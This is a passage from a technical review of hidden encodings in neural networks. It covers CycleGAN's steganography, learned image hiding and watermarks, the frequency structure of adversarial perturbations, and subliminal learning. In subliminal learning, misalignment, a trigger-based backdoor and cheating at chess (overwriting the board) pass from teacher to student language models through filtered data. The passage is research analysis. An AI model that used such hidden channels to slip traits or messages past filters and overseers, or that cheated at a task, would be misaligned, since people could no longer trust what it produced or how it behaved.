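Each edit changed the map far beyond the area around the tree, although $G$ still drew the tree when Chu and colleagues masked out the distant pixels. The encoding did not always work in an entirely different map, where adding $\Delta'$ sometimes produced visual artefacts instead of a tree. The perturbations in the random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues were more consistent, since a new network could learn the classes from them. It is unclear whether a new network could learn anything similar about trees from CycleGAN's maps.

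### The cooperative attack

Suppose an attacker wants $G$ to draw one particular photograph $x^*$. The attacker can use gradient descent to search for a map that makes it do so:

$$y^*=\arg\min_y\left\|G(y)-x^*\right\|$$

Chu and colleagues found that an invisible change to almost any map was enough. They then pointed out that the part of the cycle loss that concerns photographs has almost the same form:

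$$\min_{F,G}\left\|G(F(x))-x\right\|$$

CycleGAN's training produces a network $F$ that computes a suitable map in one pass, without a new search for each target. The target is the photograph that $F$ started from. Chu and colleagues therefore regard this training as a continual adversarial attack on $G$, with $F$ generating the adversarial examples.

In adversarial training, the attack maximizes the loss and the network learns to minimize that maximum, which makes it resist the attack. CycleGAN instead trains both networks to minimize the cycle loss. The gradient of the reconstruction error adjusts $F$ to send a more useful signal and $G$ to respond more strongly to it. Chu and colleagues say that $G$ cooperates in the attack "by learning to become increasingly susceptible".

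Chu and colleagues report in one sentence, without figures, that the perturbation needed to force a chosen photograph became smaller during training. Part of this effect could have another cause. $G$ produces poor photographs early in training, so forcing it to produce a convincing one might take a large change even if it were not learning to read a hidden signal. Comparing $G$ with a generator trained to turn maps into photographs without the cycle loss would help separate the two explanations, but they do not do this. They cite earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another type of generative network, in which forcing a chosen output required noticeable changes to the input. Extreme sensitivity therefore doesn't seem to be inevitable in networks that produce images.

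The paper is short and covers one type of model trained on a small collection of images. The hidden signal is well supported, because the contrast, noise and compression tests give consistent results. The cooperation argument is plausible given how the loss works, but the measurements supporting it are limited.

If the argument is right, hidden encodings differ from non-robust features in why the network becomes sensitive to tiny changes. $G$'s sensitivity lowers the loss directly, whereas an ordinary classifier's is a side effect of learning to predict labels.

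*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, describes CycleGAN's behaviour as collusion between learned models. It presents the case alongside an experiment with simulated robots, in which one network applied forces to two others that were learning to move and was rewarded for the gap between their scores. The network learned to push one noticeably harder than the other, and the researchers never fully established how it told them apart. CycleGAN's behaviour is easier to explain, because the gradient of a single reconstruction error passes through both generators and can coordinate them without any other channel.

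### Other image translators

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, looked for the same behaviour in two other translators, UNIT and MUNIT. MUNIT does not normally have an explicit cycle loss, so they added one. Besides aerial photographs, they used frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto, which the models had to translate into segmentation maps, where each pixel's colour gives the type of object it belongs to, such as road, car or building.

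In one example, CycleGAN coloured a car in the map as part building and part tree, yet the frame reconstructed from that map showed the original car. $G$ must therefore have used something other than the visible colours to draw the car.

Segmentation maps also allow a direct test, because real ones use only a few colours. Bashkirova and colleagues changed every pixel in a generated map to the nearest permitted colour, which removes faint variation but leaves the visible content almost unchanged. They did the same for the aerial maps. The table shows the resulting rise in reconstruction error and the spread of the results.

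| Translator | Game frames | Aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 ± 6.1 | 21.8 ± 5.2 |
| UNIT | 6.4 ± 11.7 | 19.6 ± 6.1 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 ± 8.9 | 21.4 ± 7.9 |

All three models depended on faint variation when they reconstructed aerial photographs. For the game frames, the results for UNIT and MUNIT are smaller than their spread, so this test does not establish much. But faint noise disrupted both models' reconstructions of those frames, which suggests that their generated images also contained some hidden information.

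Bashkirova and colleagues also tested CycleGAN on a task that did not require hiding information. The two image collections showed two computer-generated people performing the same actions against the same backgrounds, so each image had exactly one counterpart. CycleGAN was still about six times as sensitive to noise as a version trained with noise between the generators (6.5 against 1.1 on their scale). Bashkirova and colleagues conclude that CycleGAN hides information even when the translation loses none. If so, a difference in detail between the two kinds of image is not the only cause, and hiding information may be easier to learn than translating correctly. But a network can be sensitive to noise without using a hidden message, so this evidence is weaker than the colour test.

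The hidden signal may also affect other models trained on the generated images. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into synthetic microscope images, then trained another network on them to find nuclei. Filtering out the hidden signal improved that network's results on two public datasets. The signal may have misled the network, but the improvement could also have come from more accurate nuclei, which a CycleGAN may generate when it cannot hide information. *StegoGAN* (2024) instead uses the hiding to translate between collections whose images do not correspond one to one.

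No one seems to have reported unplanned hiding of this kind in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Researchers have used them to hide pictures on purpose. *Secret-Stego Dissimilarity as a Design Axis* (2026) compares four such methods, which generate a new image to carry the secret instead of altering an existing one. In one of them, a caption describing the secret picture serves as the key. Standard diffusion training has no second network that must rebuild a source image from the output, so its loss does not reward hidden encodings. A diffusion model trained inside a cycle like CycleGAN's might behave differently.

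### Networks trained to hide a picture

A designer can also set up the cooperation deliberately. Baluja (2017), in *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, trained three networks together to hide one colour photograph inside another of the same size. The first network converts the secret picture into features such as edges, which are easier to store compactly. The second combines them with the cover picture to produce the carrier, and the third recovers the secret from the carrier alone. The loss is

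$$L=\left\|c-c'\right\|+\beta\left\|s-s'\right\|$$

where $c$ is the cover picture, $c'$ the carrier, $s$ the secret picture and $s'$ the recovered version. The first term adjusts only the two networks that make the carrier, while the second adjusts all three. As in CycleGAN, the sender and the receiver learn from the same reconstruction error. CycleGAN's discriminator accepts anything that looks like a map, however, whereas Baluja's carrier has to match one particular picture.

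With $\beta$ set to 1, the carrier differed from the cover by an average of 3.0 brightness levels out of 256, and the recovered secret differed from the original by 3.2. A simple alternative, replacing the four lowest-order bits of every number in the cover with the four highest-order bits of the secret, gave errors of 5.4 and 4.0. The networks were more efficient partly because they could use regularities in ordinary photographs. The recovered picture was extremely noisy when the cover was plain white and the secret was random noise or a set of bright pink circles.

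Estimates of how much these networks hide differ widely. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) puts the capacity at 24 bits per pixel, compared with less than 0.5 for HUGO, an established method that does not use neural networks. The 24 bits are the full size of the uncompressed secret picture. Baluja's own estimate works out at 1 to 4 bits per pixel, which is more realistic because the recovered picture is only approximate and much of a photograph is predictable from the rest. Even 1 bit per pixel adds up to 8 kilobytes in an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

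Baluja also added a little noise to the carrier during training, enough to occasionally flip the lowest-order bits, so that the networks wouldn't store the whole secret there. The trained networks spread it over the other bits as well. Stronger forms of this technique can make a hidden message much harder to destroy.

### Messages that survive damage

HiDDeN, the encoder and decoder pair described earlier, applies the technique systematically. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues placed a noise layer between the two networks that damaged each altered photograph during training, for example by blurring or cropping it, before the decoder received it. Any part of the signal that the damage erased could not reduce the decoder's errors, so training pushed the encoder towards patterns that survived and the decoder towards reading them in their damaged form.

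JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Rounding gives training no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained with a substitute for JPEG compression that deleted most of the fine patterns, and then tested the networks on real JPEG files.

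Each colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels carried 30 hidden bits. After JPEG compression, networks trained on undamaged images recovered 50% of the bits, the same as guessing, while networks trained with a substitute for JPEG compression recovered 85%. Networks trained on crops recovered at least 95% after a crop that kept a tenth of the image. A single pair of networks trained on all the types of damage usually did nearly as well as a pair trained on one type.

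Making the messages survive damage required larger changes to the photographs. In the brightness channel, the typical change was about 1.5 levels out of 256 for the pair trained without damage, about 5 for the pair trained on all types of damage, and about 8 for the pair trained against JPEG compression. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues still describe the altered photographs as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

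HiDDeN's encodings also varied from one training run to the next. A steganalysis program with access to the trained encoder told altered photographs from untouched ones 98% of the time. With access only to five other encoders that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. This suggests that the form of the encoding depends heavily on the starting weights, though it does not test whether one decoder can read another encoder's messages. By contrast, Crawford and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights respond to many of the same adversarial perturbations, especially the larger ones.

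### A learned watermark in use

A watermark is a hidden message that identifies where an image came from. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the one that Google adds to its AI-generated pictures. By October 2025, Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder $f$ adds the watermark after another model has generated the picture, and a decoder $g$ looks for it later. They write the training problem for a message $c$ as

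$$\min_{f,g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,c,\tau}\left[\ell\left(g(\tau(f(x,c))),c\right)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a crop or a colour filter. The term $\ell$ measures errors in the recovered message, and $d$ measures the visible difference between the marked and unmarked images. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but it uses the average over random alterations instead of the worst case.

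Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version available to outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 types of alteration. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly reported a watermark in an average of 0.1% of unmarked images. With alterations of random strength, SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of the watermarks. The next table gives the percentages for SynthID-O and three other learned watermarks at the most severe settings.

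| Alteration | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.0 | 84.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Overlays | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Image quality | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Spatial | 100.0 | 76.0 | 51.7 | 15.6 |
| Combinations | 98.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| All alterations | 99.7 | 83.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 |

Noise that would have destroyed CycleGAN's signal hardly affects any of these watermarks. The older methods are much less robust to spatial changes, which move pixels around. StegaStamp survived every noise test but only about a sixth of the spatial ones, even though it leaves more visible artefacts than the other methods. Robustness to one kind of damage is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another. Gowal and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, and SynthID-O might have a smaller advantage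 on alterations chosen by outsiders.

Finding a watermark is easier than reading it in full. SynthID-O's message has 136 bits, and under the most severe combinations of alterations the decoder read 89.5% of them correctly, or all but about 14. A system that needs the exact message has to store it with enough redundancy to correct such errors.

These messages are tiny compared with CycleGAN's potential capacity. SynthID-O stores 17 bytes in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, where one bit in each color value would give 96 kilobytes. A robust message has to be short because many pixels must carry each bit. The networks in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) arrange the message as a grid of blocks covering the whole image, with one block for each bit. Lengthening the message from 64 bits to 1,024 shrinks each block from 1,024 pixels to 64.

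Extending a message can also fail outright. When *MetaSeal* (2025) tried to train HiDDeN on 512-bit messages, the images kept looking better, but the decoder never learned to read the messages reliably. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) reports a newer design with about 2.5 times the capacity of an earlier watermark, Pixel Seal, under common alterations and diffusion-based attempts to erase the message. *WARP* (2026), a comparison of 32 watermarking methods, finds that increasing message length no longer has to make an image look worse, and that robustness is increasingly the limiting factor.

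Hidden encodings don't have to be fragile. CycleGAN's signal is fragile because nothing damaged the maps during training. If a system compressed or resized each image before a second network tried to reconstruct the source, the same cycle loss could favour an encoding that survives those changes. That encoding would probably hold less information, but it could arise without anyone intending it.

Even the strongest watermarks are vulnerable to perturbations computed against them. Gowal and colleagues warn that an attacker can use adversarial examples to remove a watermark or make the decoder detect one that isn't there. They describe training against the worst case as "largely unsolved", and aim instead to make attacks impractical for people without access to the model. A watermark can therefore survive a severe crop but disappear after a much smaller change computed to remove it. In the medical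 images of Mouton and colleagues, fragility to computed perturbations usually accompanied fragility to ordinary damage. Learned watermarks can have the first without the second, so a signal that survives blur or compression may still be non-robust.

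## Frequency analysis of the two kinds of perturbation

CycleGAN's hidden signal was mostly faint variation from one pixel to the next, and many adversarial perturbations also look like fine noise. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) compared patterns that fool a classifier with patterns that carry a hidden picture. They concluded that both work because neural networks are highly sensitive to fine detail.

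### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each one. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture. Low frequencies make up broad shapes and gradual shading, while fur and sharp edges need high frequencies. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest wave alternates from one pixel to the next and repeats 112 times. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the picture, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones.

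Zhang and colleagues summarise an image's frequencies in one number, the entropy of its Fourier transform $z$:

$$E(z)=-\sum_{i,j}P(z(i,j))\log P(z(i,j))$$

Here $P(z(i,j))$ is the probability of one element of the transform. They treat high entropy as a sign that more of the energy is at high frequencies. This is reasonable for photographs, because their energy is normally concentrated at low frequencies. But entropy measures only how widely the energy is spread, so swapping the strengths of the low and high frequencies would not change it.

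### Two universal patterns

Attackers usually compute an adversarial perturbation for one image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images. To make one, Zhang and colleagues started with a blank pattern and added it to a random batch of ImageNet photographs. They then changed the pattern to raise the classifier's average loss over the batch, and repeated this with new batches. No pixel value in the pattern could exceed 10/255. On photographs from outside the training set, the patterns fooled five networks 86% to 94% of the time.

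The method for hiding pictures comes from *UDH* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020). Its encoder receives only the secret $S$, whereas Baluja's also receives the cover. The UDH encoder turns $S$ into a faint pattern $S_e$, called a universal secret perturbation, which the sender can add to any cover. A decoder then produces the recovered picture $S'$ from the resulting carrier. The two networks train together on Baluja's loss with $\beta$ set to 0.75, where the difference between the cover and the carrier is now $S_e$. In the 2021 experiments, the carrier differed from the cover by an average of 2.4 brightness levels out of 256, and the recovered picture differed from the secret by 3.5. An encoder that also received the cover did about equally well, with errors of 2.4 and 3.4.

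Zhang and colleagues then made universal adversarial perturbations without low frequencies. These still fooled the five networks at rates of 78% to 92%. Smoothing the perturbations, which weakens the high frequencies, reduced their success much more than removing the low frequencies did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation must have high frequencies to fool a classifier on most images.

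For VGG19, one of the five networks, the filter removed only waves that repeat fewer than 30 times in both directions, which are about 7% of all the wave patterns in a picture 224 pixels wide. The "high" frequencies that remained therefore included the middle ones, so the test does not show that the finest detail causes the effect.

### Why a hidden picture needs to differ from its cover

The decoder receives the sum of a photograph and a much fainter pattern, and has to separate them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether making the secret faint was enough for this to work. They replaced the encoder with a fixed rule that divided every value in the secret by ten, and trained only a decoder to reverse it. The decoder recovered the secret reasonably well from the faint copy alone, but failed when they added the copy to a cover photograph.

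A faint copy of a secret photograph has the same kinds of shape and shading as the cover image, so a slightly dark patch could belong to either. A trained encoder avoids this problem by turning even the smooth areas of the secret into fine, repeating texture. The decoder can then ignore the broad shading and recover the secret from the texture.

The scaling test shows only that the secret must differ from the cover in some way the decoder can recognise. UDH provides evidence that the networks use frequency to distinguish the two. Filtering the high frequencies out of a carrier made recovery fail completely, even when the encoder had received the cover. When three encoders learned to hide three pictures in the same cover, each used a different region of the high frequencies.

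Zhang and colleagues also varied the two pictures. The table gives the average error in the recovered secret, in brightness levels out of 256. Flat images have a single colour, and noise images have random pixels.

| Cover | Flat secret | Natural secret | Noise secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.34 | 1.85 | 48.06 |
| Natural | 1.77 | 3.52 | 49.48 |
| Noise | 87.45 | 98.33 | 100.47 |

A noisy cover has strong high frequencies of its own, which mask the secret pattern. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the failure with noisy secrets to frequency, but the cause there must be partly different, because recovery fails even with a flat cover, which has no high frequencies to mask the secret. As with Baluja's networks, the encoder has no regularities to exploit in random pixels. An error of 48 is only somewhat better than the roughly 64 that a decoder would get by guessing mid-grey everywhere.

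Noise in the cover also mainly harms encoders that can't adapt to it. In the UDH experiments, adding noise of up to 50/255 to the cover raised the universal method's error to 52.3, but the error was only 5.9 for the method whose encoder receives the cover. Brightening the whole carrier by 50/255 had the opposite effect, leaving the universal method's error at 3.5 and raising the other method's to 32.4.

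Like HiDDeN's messages, hidden pictures can survive blur and compression if the networks are trained with that damage. Blurring the carrier raised the recovery error to 53.2 for networks trained on undamaged carriers, but only to 4.0 for networks trained with the same blur. For JPEG compression, the errors were 57.0 and 19.2. Blur weakens high frequencies most, so the encoder probably learned to rely more on the frequencies that survive. High frequencies therefore seem convenient for hiding a picture in a photograph, but not necessary.

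### Why the classifier responds to fine detail

To test the classifier VGG19, Zhang and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. The result looks like the first photograph to people. When the cut-off between low and high frequencies was 10 repeats across the picture, VGG19 assigned the first photograph's class in 0.5% of cases and the second's in 20.4%.

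VGG19 recognised 31.1% of photographs from the high-frequency part alone and 10.6% from the low-frequency part alone. This comparison favours the high frequencies, because the low-frequency part had less than 1% of the wave patterns. But when the two were combined, the low-frequency part lost nearly all of its accuracy and the high-frequency part lost only about a third, so the high frequencies still dominated.

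Zhang and colleagues also ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by attack success, by the decoder's error in recovering pictures of them, and by entropy. The rankings by attack success and recovery error had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their similarities to the entropy ranking were 0.68 and 0.77 respectively. They conclude that frequency links the two tasks. This is strong evidence only if they subtracted the average rank before computing the similarities, and they do not say whether they did. Without that step, two random rankings of 1,000 classes would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

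Even if frequency does link the two kinds of perturbation, the link could come from the photographs rather than from a property that all neural networks share. Photographs vary a lot at low frequencies and little at high ones, so a change of a given size stands out more at high frequencies. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, high frequencies are the directions in which a small step covers many standard deviations. A classifier could learn to use them because they help predict the class, and a decoder could learn to use them because the cover image interferes less there.

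### One pattern that does both jobs

Zhang and colleagues then trained an encoder to make patterns that carry a secret picture and also fool a classifier $M$. They added a third term to the loss:

$$L=\|S_e\|+\beta\|S'-S\|+\gamma\,\mathrm{NCE}(M(C'),y)$$

$C'$ is the carrier, $y$ is the correct label and NCE is the negative of the classifier's usual loss, so lowering it increases the classifier's error. Training updated only the encoder and decoder, not the classifier. The limit on the patterns was again 10/255.

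| Network | Fooling rate, ordinary pattern | Fooling rate, low frequencies removed | Fooling rate, pattern with a hidden picture | Error in the recovered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 13.6 |
| GoogleNet | 86.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 8.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 14.2 |
| VGG19 | 94.4% | 90.1% | 95.8% | 11.1 |
| ResNet152 | 86.7% | 78.4% | 90.3% | 11.9 |

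The combined patterns fooled the classifiers about as often as the ordinary ones. The hidden picture was still recoverable, but the recovery error was 2.5 to 4 times the 3.5 that the encoder achieved when it only had to hide a picture.

The result shows that the two signals can share a carrier and a size limit, but not that they work in the same way. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, which leaves room for one component that affects the classifier and another that the decoder reads. Similarly, UDH can hide three secrets in one cover by adding three separate patterns to it. Training on a combined loss will find a pattern with both effects whenever one exists, whatever the reason for each effect.

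The higher recovery error is also inconclusive, because the two signals could be competing for the same frequencies or could be independent components that share one size limit. A more informative test would be to try removing the part that fools the classifier and measure whether the hidden picture disappears with it. If the picture survived, the two effects would be separable.

### Adversarial examples at other frequencies

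Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial examples are not strictly high-frequency. They computed adversarial perturbations for each CIFAR-10 test image and averaged their Fourier transforms. For an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they were high-frequency only compared with photographs. Perturbations for an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs.

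Yin and colleagues also trained ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. One reached over 30% accuracy on images that looked like blobs of colour, and another reached 50% on fine detail that people could barely see. Both ends of the frequency range therefore contain useful features. Yin and colleagues suggest that the nearly invisible features are related to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, and warn that a perturbation's frequencies depend on how the attacker constructs it.

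Zhang and colleagues reply that this work concerns perturbations computed for single images, while their claim is about universal ones. To support the distinction, they compared VGG19's internal features for a perturbed image with its features for the perturbation alone. With a universal perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.75 in the later layers. With an image-specific perturbation, it was close to 0 in every layer. A universal perturbation therefore has an effect of its own, whereas an image-specific one works only in combination with its image.

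The same division appears among hidden images. A decoder can recover the secret from the perturbation alone if the perturbation is universal, but not if the encoder adapted it to the cover image. The reply is therefore fair, but it narrows the conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues used image-specific perturbations in their experiments, so a finding about universal ones may not apply to non-robust features in general.

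Some of Yin and colleagues' other results also count against the claim about universal perturbations. They added single waves, repeating at most 31 times across the picture, to ImageNet photographs and found that an ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves cut accuracy to below 30%. The same wave works on many images, so it is a universal perturbation, though these waves were larger than 10/255.

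*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) describes universal perturbations made from texture formulas used in computer graphics. A single pattern could fool a classifier on up to 90% of images. No one had trained the patterns and classifiers to work together, whereas a hidden picture needs a decoder that can read its encoding.

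The frequencies that matter also vary with the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks tend to use high frequencies, while attacks on ImageNet networks tend to use low and middle ones. They argue that the belief that adversarial examples are high-frequency came largely from experiments on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet network relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

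The network's design also matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed adversarial examples through low-pass filters of different widths. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step, classified the filtered adversarial and ordinary images about equally well. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, already had an accuracy gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the two.

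Attackers can also choose a perturbation's frequency. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes mostly low-frequency perturbations made through a generative model's internal representation. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), with perturbations limited to 8/255, attacks on models that process both images and text succeeded 79% of the time at low frequencies and 82% at high frequencies.

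Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether a network's reliance on particular spatial frequencies makes it vulnerable. They started with networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex, which are harder to fool than ordinary ones. Across these networks and several controls, robustness rose with the share of the perturbation's power between 28 and 56 repeats per image, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

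Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to rely on chosen frequencies by scrambling the rest in 30% or 50% of the training images. Favouring the 28-to-56 range did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring low frequencies helped only a little, even though it changed the networks' reliance on frequency far more than training with brain data had. They conclude that the change in frequency is probably a by-product of more human-like features, not the main reason for the robustness. If so, finding that adversarial examples and hidden pictures share a frequency range would not establish that they have the same cause.

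### Adversarial attacks as a message code

A sender can also use adversarial perturbations to hide a message. *Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) uses the classes of an ordinary classifier as an alphabet. With ten classes, the sender writes the message as a string of digits and perturbs one image per digit so that the classifier assigns it to the matching class. A 52-bit message takes 16 images. The recipient runs the same classifier on the images to recover the digits. Conversely, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet and Furon, 2020) uses steganalysis to detect adversarial images.

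Here the perturbation is a hidden encoding because the sender and receiver agree to use it as one, and the classifier can decode it without being trained to. The classifier is also the key, so the method depends on perturbations that do not transfer to other networks. An interceptor with some knowledge of the classifier recovered less than 13% of the message. Many of the perturbations in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments would make poor codes because they contain features that other networks can learn.

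*Evasion Attack STeganography* (2021), by the same group, puts many bits in one image. It removes the classifier's last layer and treats each output of the layer below as one bit. On CIFAR-10, with 410-bit messages and changes limited to 8/255, an average of 50.7% of the bits were correct, which is no better than guessing. The best result was 58.6%. With effectively no limit, when the changes can be visible, the average was 78.2% and the best result 86.2%. With a network for the larger ImageNet pictures and 1,024-bit messages, 74.2% of the bits were correct at 8/255 and 97.4% without the limit.

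The 2019 version reports up to 100% recovery after JPEG compression, and the 2021 version up to 87%. But the 2021 figure is the share of bits that read the same before and after compression, whether or not they match the original message. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of the bits can therefore survive compression even though the carrier never held the message correctly.

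## Traits passed on through generated text and numbers

The hidden pictures and messages described so far exist because a loss rewarded them or a sender computed them. In subliminal learning, the teacher model's trait leaves a trace in its output as a by-product, although nobody asks the teacher to hide anything and no loss rewards it for doing so.

### From a list of numbers to a favourite animal

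In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first give a language model a trait. The simplest way is to tell it that it loves owls in a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation. Fine-tuning it on examples of the trait also works. They then give this model, the teacher, a few numbers of up to three digits and ask it to continue the list. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Cloud and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the remaining requests and answers, without the owl prompt, and then ask it dozens of questions such as what its favourite animal is.

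The paper compares this student with the original model and with a second student trained on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt. The second comparison matters because training on any long series of numbers might change how a model answers questions about animals.

The rise in owl answers from 12% to more than 60% occurred in one of OpenAI's models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher that loved cats, students named the cat in 67.7% of answers, compared with 2.0% for the original model. The 67.7% figure is an average over six training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 86%, so the effect's strength varies a lot between runs.

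Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated, but students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. They also had the teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned too, while students of aligned teachers did not. The number lists are the cleaner test because written solutions leave more room for hints that the filter missed.

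### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Traits like a preference for owls are simple, since a single sentence in a prompt can produce them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on traits that take much more training to produce.

One trait was the ability to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. No language model could have been trained on this function before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it, after which its predictions explained 92% of the variance in the outputs. Dubiński and colleagues had the teacher continue lists of words and answer ordinary instructions, then removed all digits and task-related words from the text. The predictions of a student trained on this text explained 38% of the variance. The best linear formula, fitted directly to the teacher's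 examples, explained 27%, so the student had learned part of what makes the function nonlinear.

This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words, excluding forbidden words. A student trained only on the chosen words explained none of the variance, although it did learn to answer with four whole numbers, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time.

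The ability to count letters also passed from teacher to student through ordinary text, without the probabilities. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. Accuracy reached 59.8% when Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers, which relate words to each other, in both models.

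They also tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French if a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, again with the probabilities, answered in French to 23.5% of questions with female names and none of those with male names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board position. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

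Every student fell short of its teacher, but these results show that more than a vague preference can pass through unrelated data.

### Why one training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever inputs the training uses.

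A sketch with squared error shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that the teacher's own training changed them by a small amount $\Delta$. For an input $x$, let $J_x$ be the table of how quickly each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$. One step of gradient descent to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by

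$$\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J_x^\top J_x\right]\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left\|J_x\Delta\right\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on these inputs unchanged. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step on a loss that rewards naming owls, any small change that overlaps with $\Delta$ also lowers that loss, even if the student's training inputs have nothing to do with owls.

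For example, suppose a model has two weights. Its liking for owls equals the first weight, and its number output equals the sum of both. If the teacher's first weight rises by 0.1, its number output also rises by 0.1. That output doesn't show which weight changed. When a student trains only to match it, gradient descent raises both of the student's weights by 0.05, so the student gains half of the teacher's increase in liking for owls.

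The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It gives the direction of one small step, but students take hundreds of steps, and $J_x$ changes as their weights change. It also doesn't show whether the movement is large enough to change an answer. In the sketch, the student learns from the teacher's full outputs, whereas most students in the experiments learn from one sampled number at a time. Sampling errors average out over enough data, but a filter that discards some answers can shift the average.

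The largest gap is that the theorem does not apply to a teacher with a system prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the student, making $\Delta$ zero. Extending the theorem to the owl experiment would require showing that the prompt affects the model much as a small change of weights would.

Cloud and colleagues' experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is closer to the theorem. The network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare. The teacher trains on labelled digits through the ten digit outputs. Nothing trains the spare outputs directly, but they change because they depend on the same hidden layers. A student with the teacher's starting weights then trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student classifies more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10%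 for guessing, though it never trained on a digit or a label. The student's weights from the last hidden layer to the digit outputs never change, so the improvement comes entirely from the hidden layers.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated this with students that could change their weights only through LoRA. Given enough noise images, the students' accuracy rose with LoRA rank up to about 16, then levelled off. Up to that rank, a student was about as accurate as the teacher would have been with its own weight change truncated to the same rank. Here the student seems to copy the main directions of the teacher's weight change, as expected from the sketch.

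### Where the trait lies in the numbers

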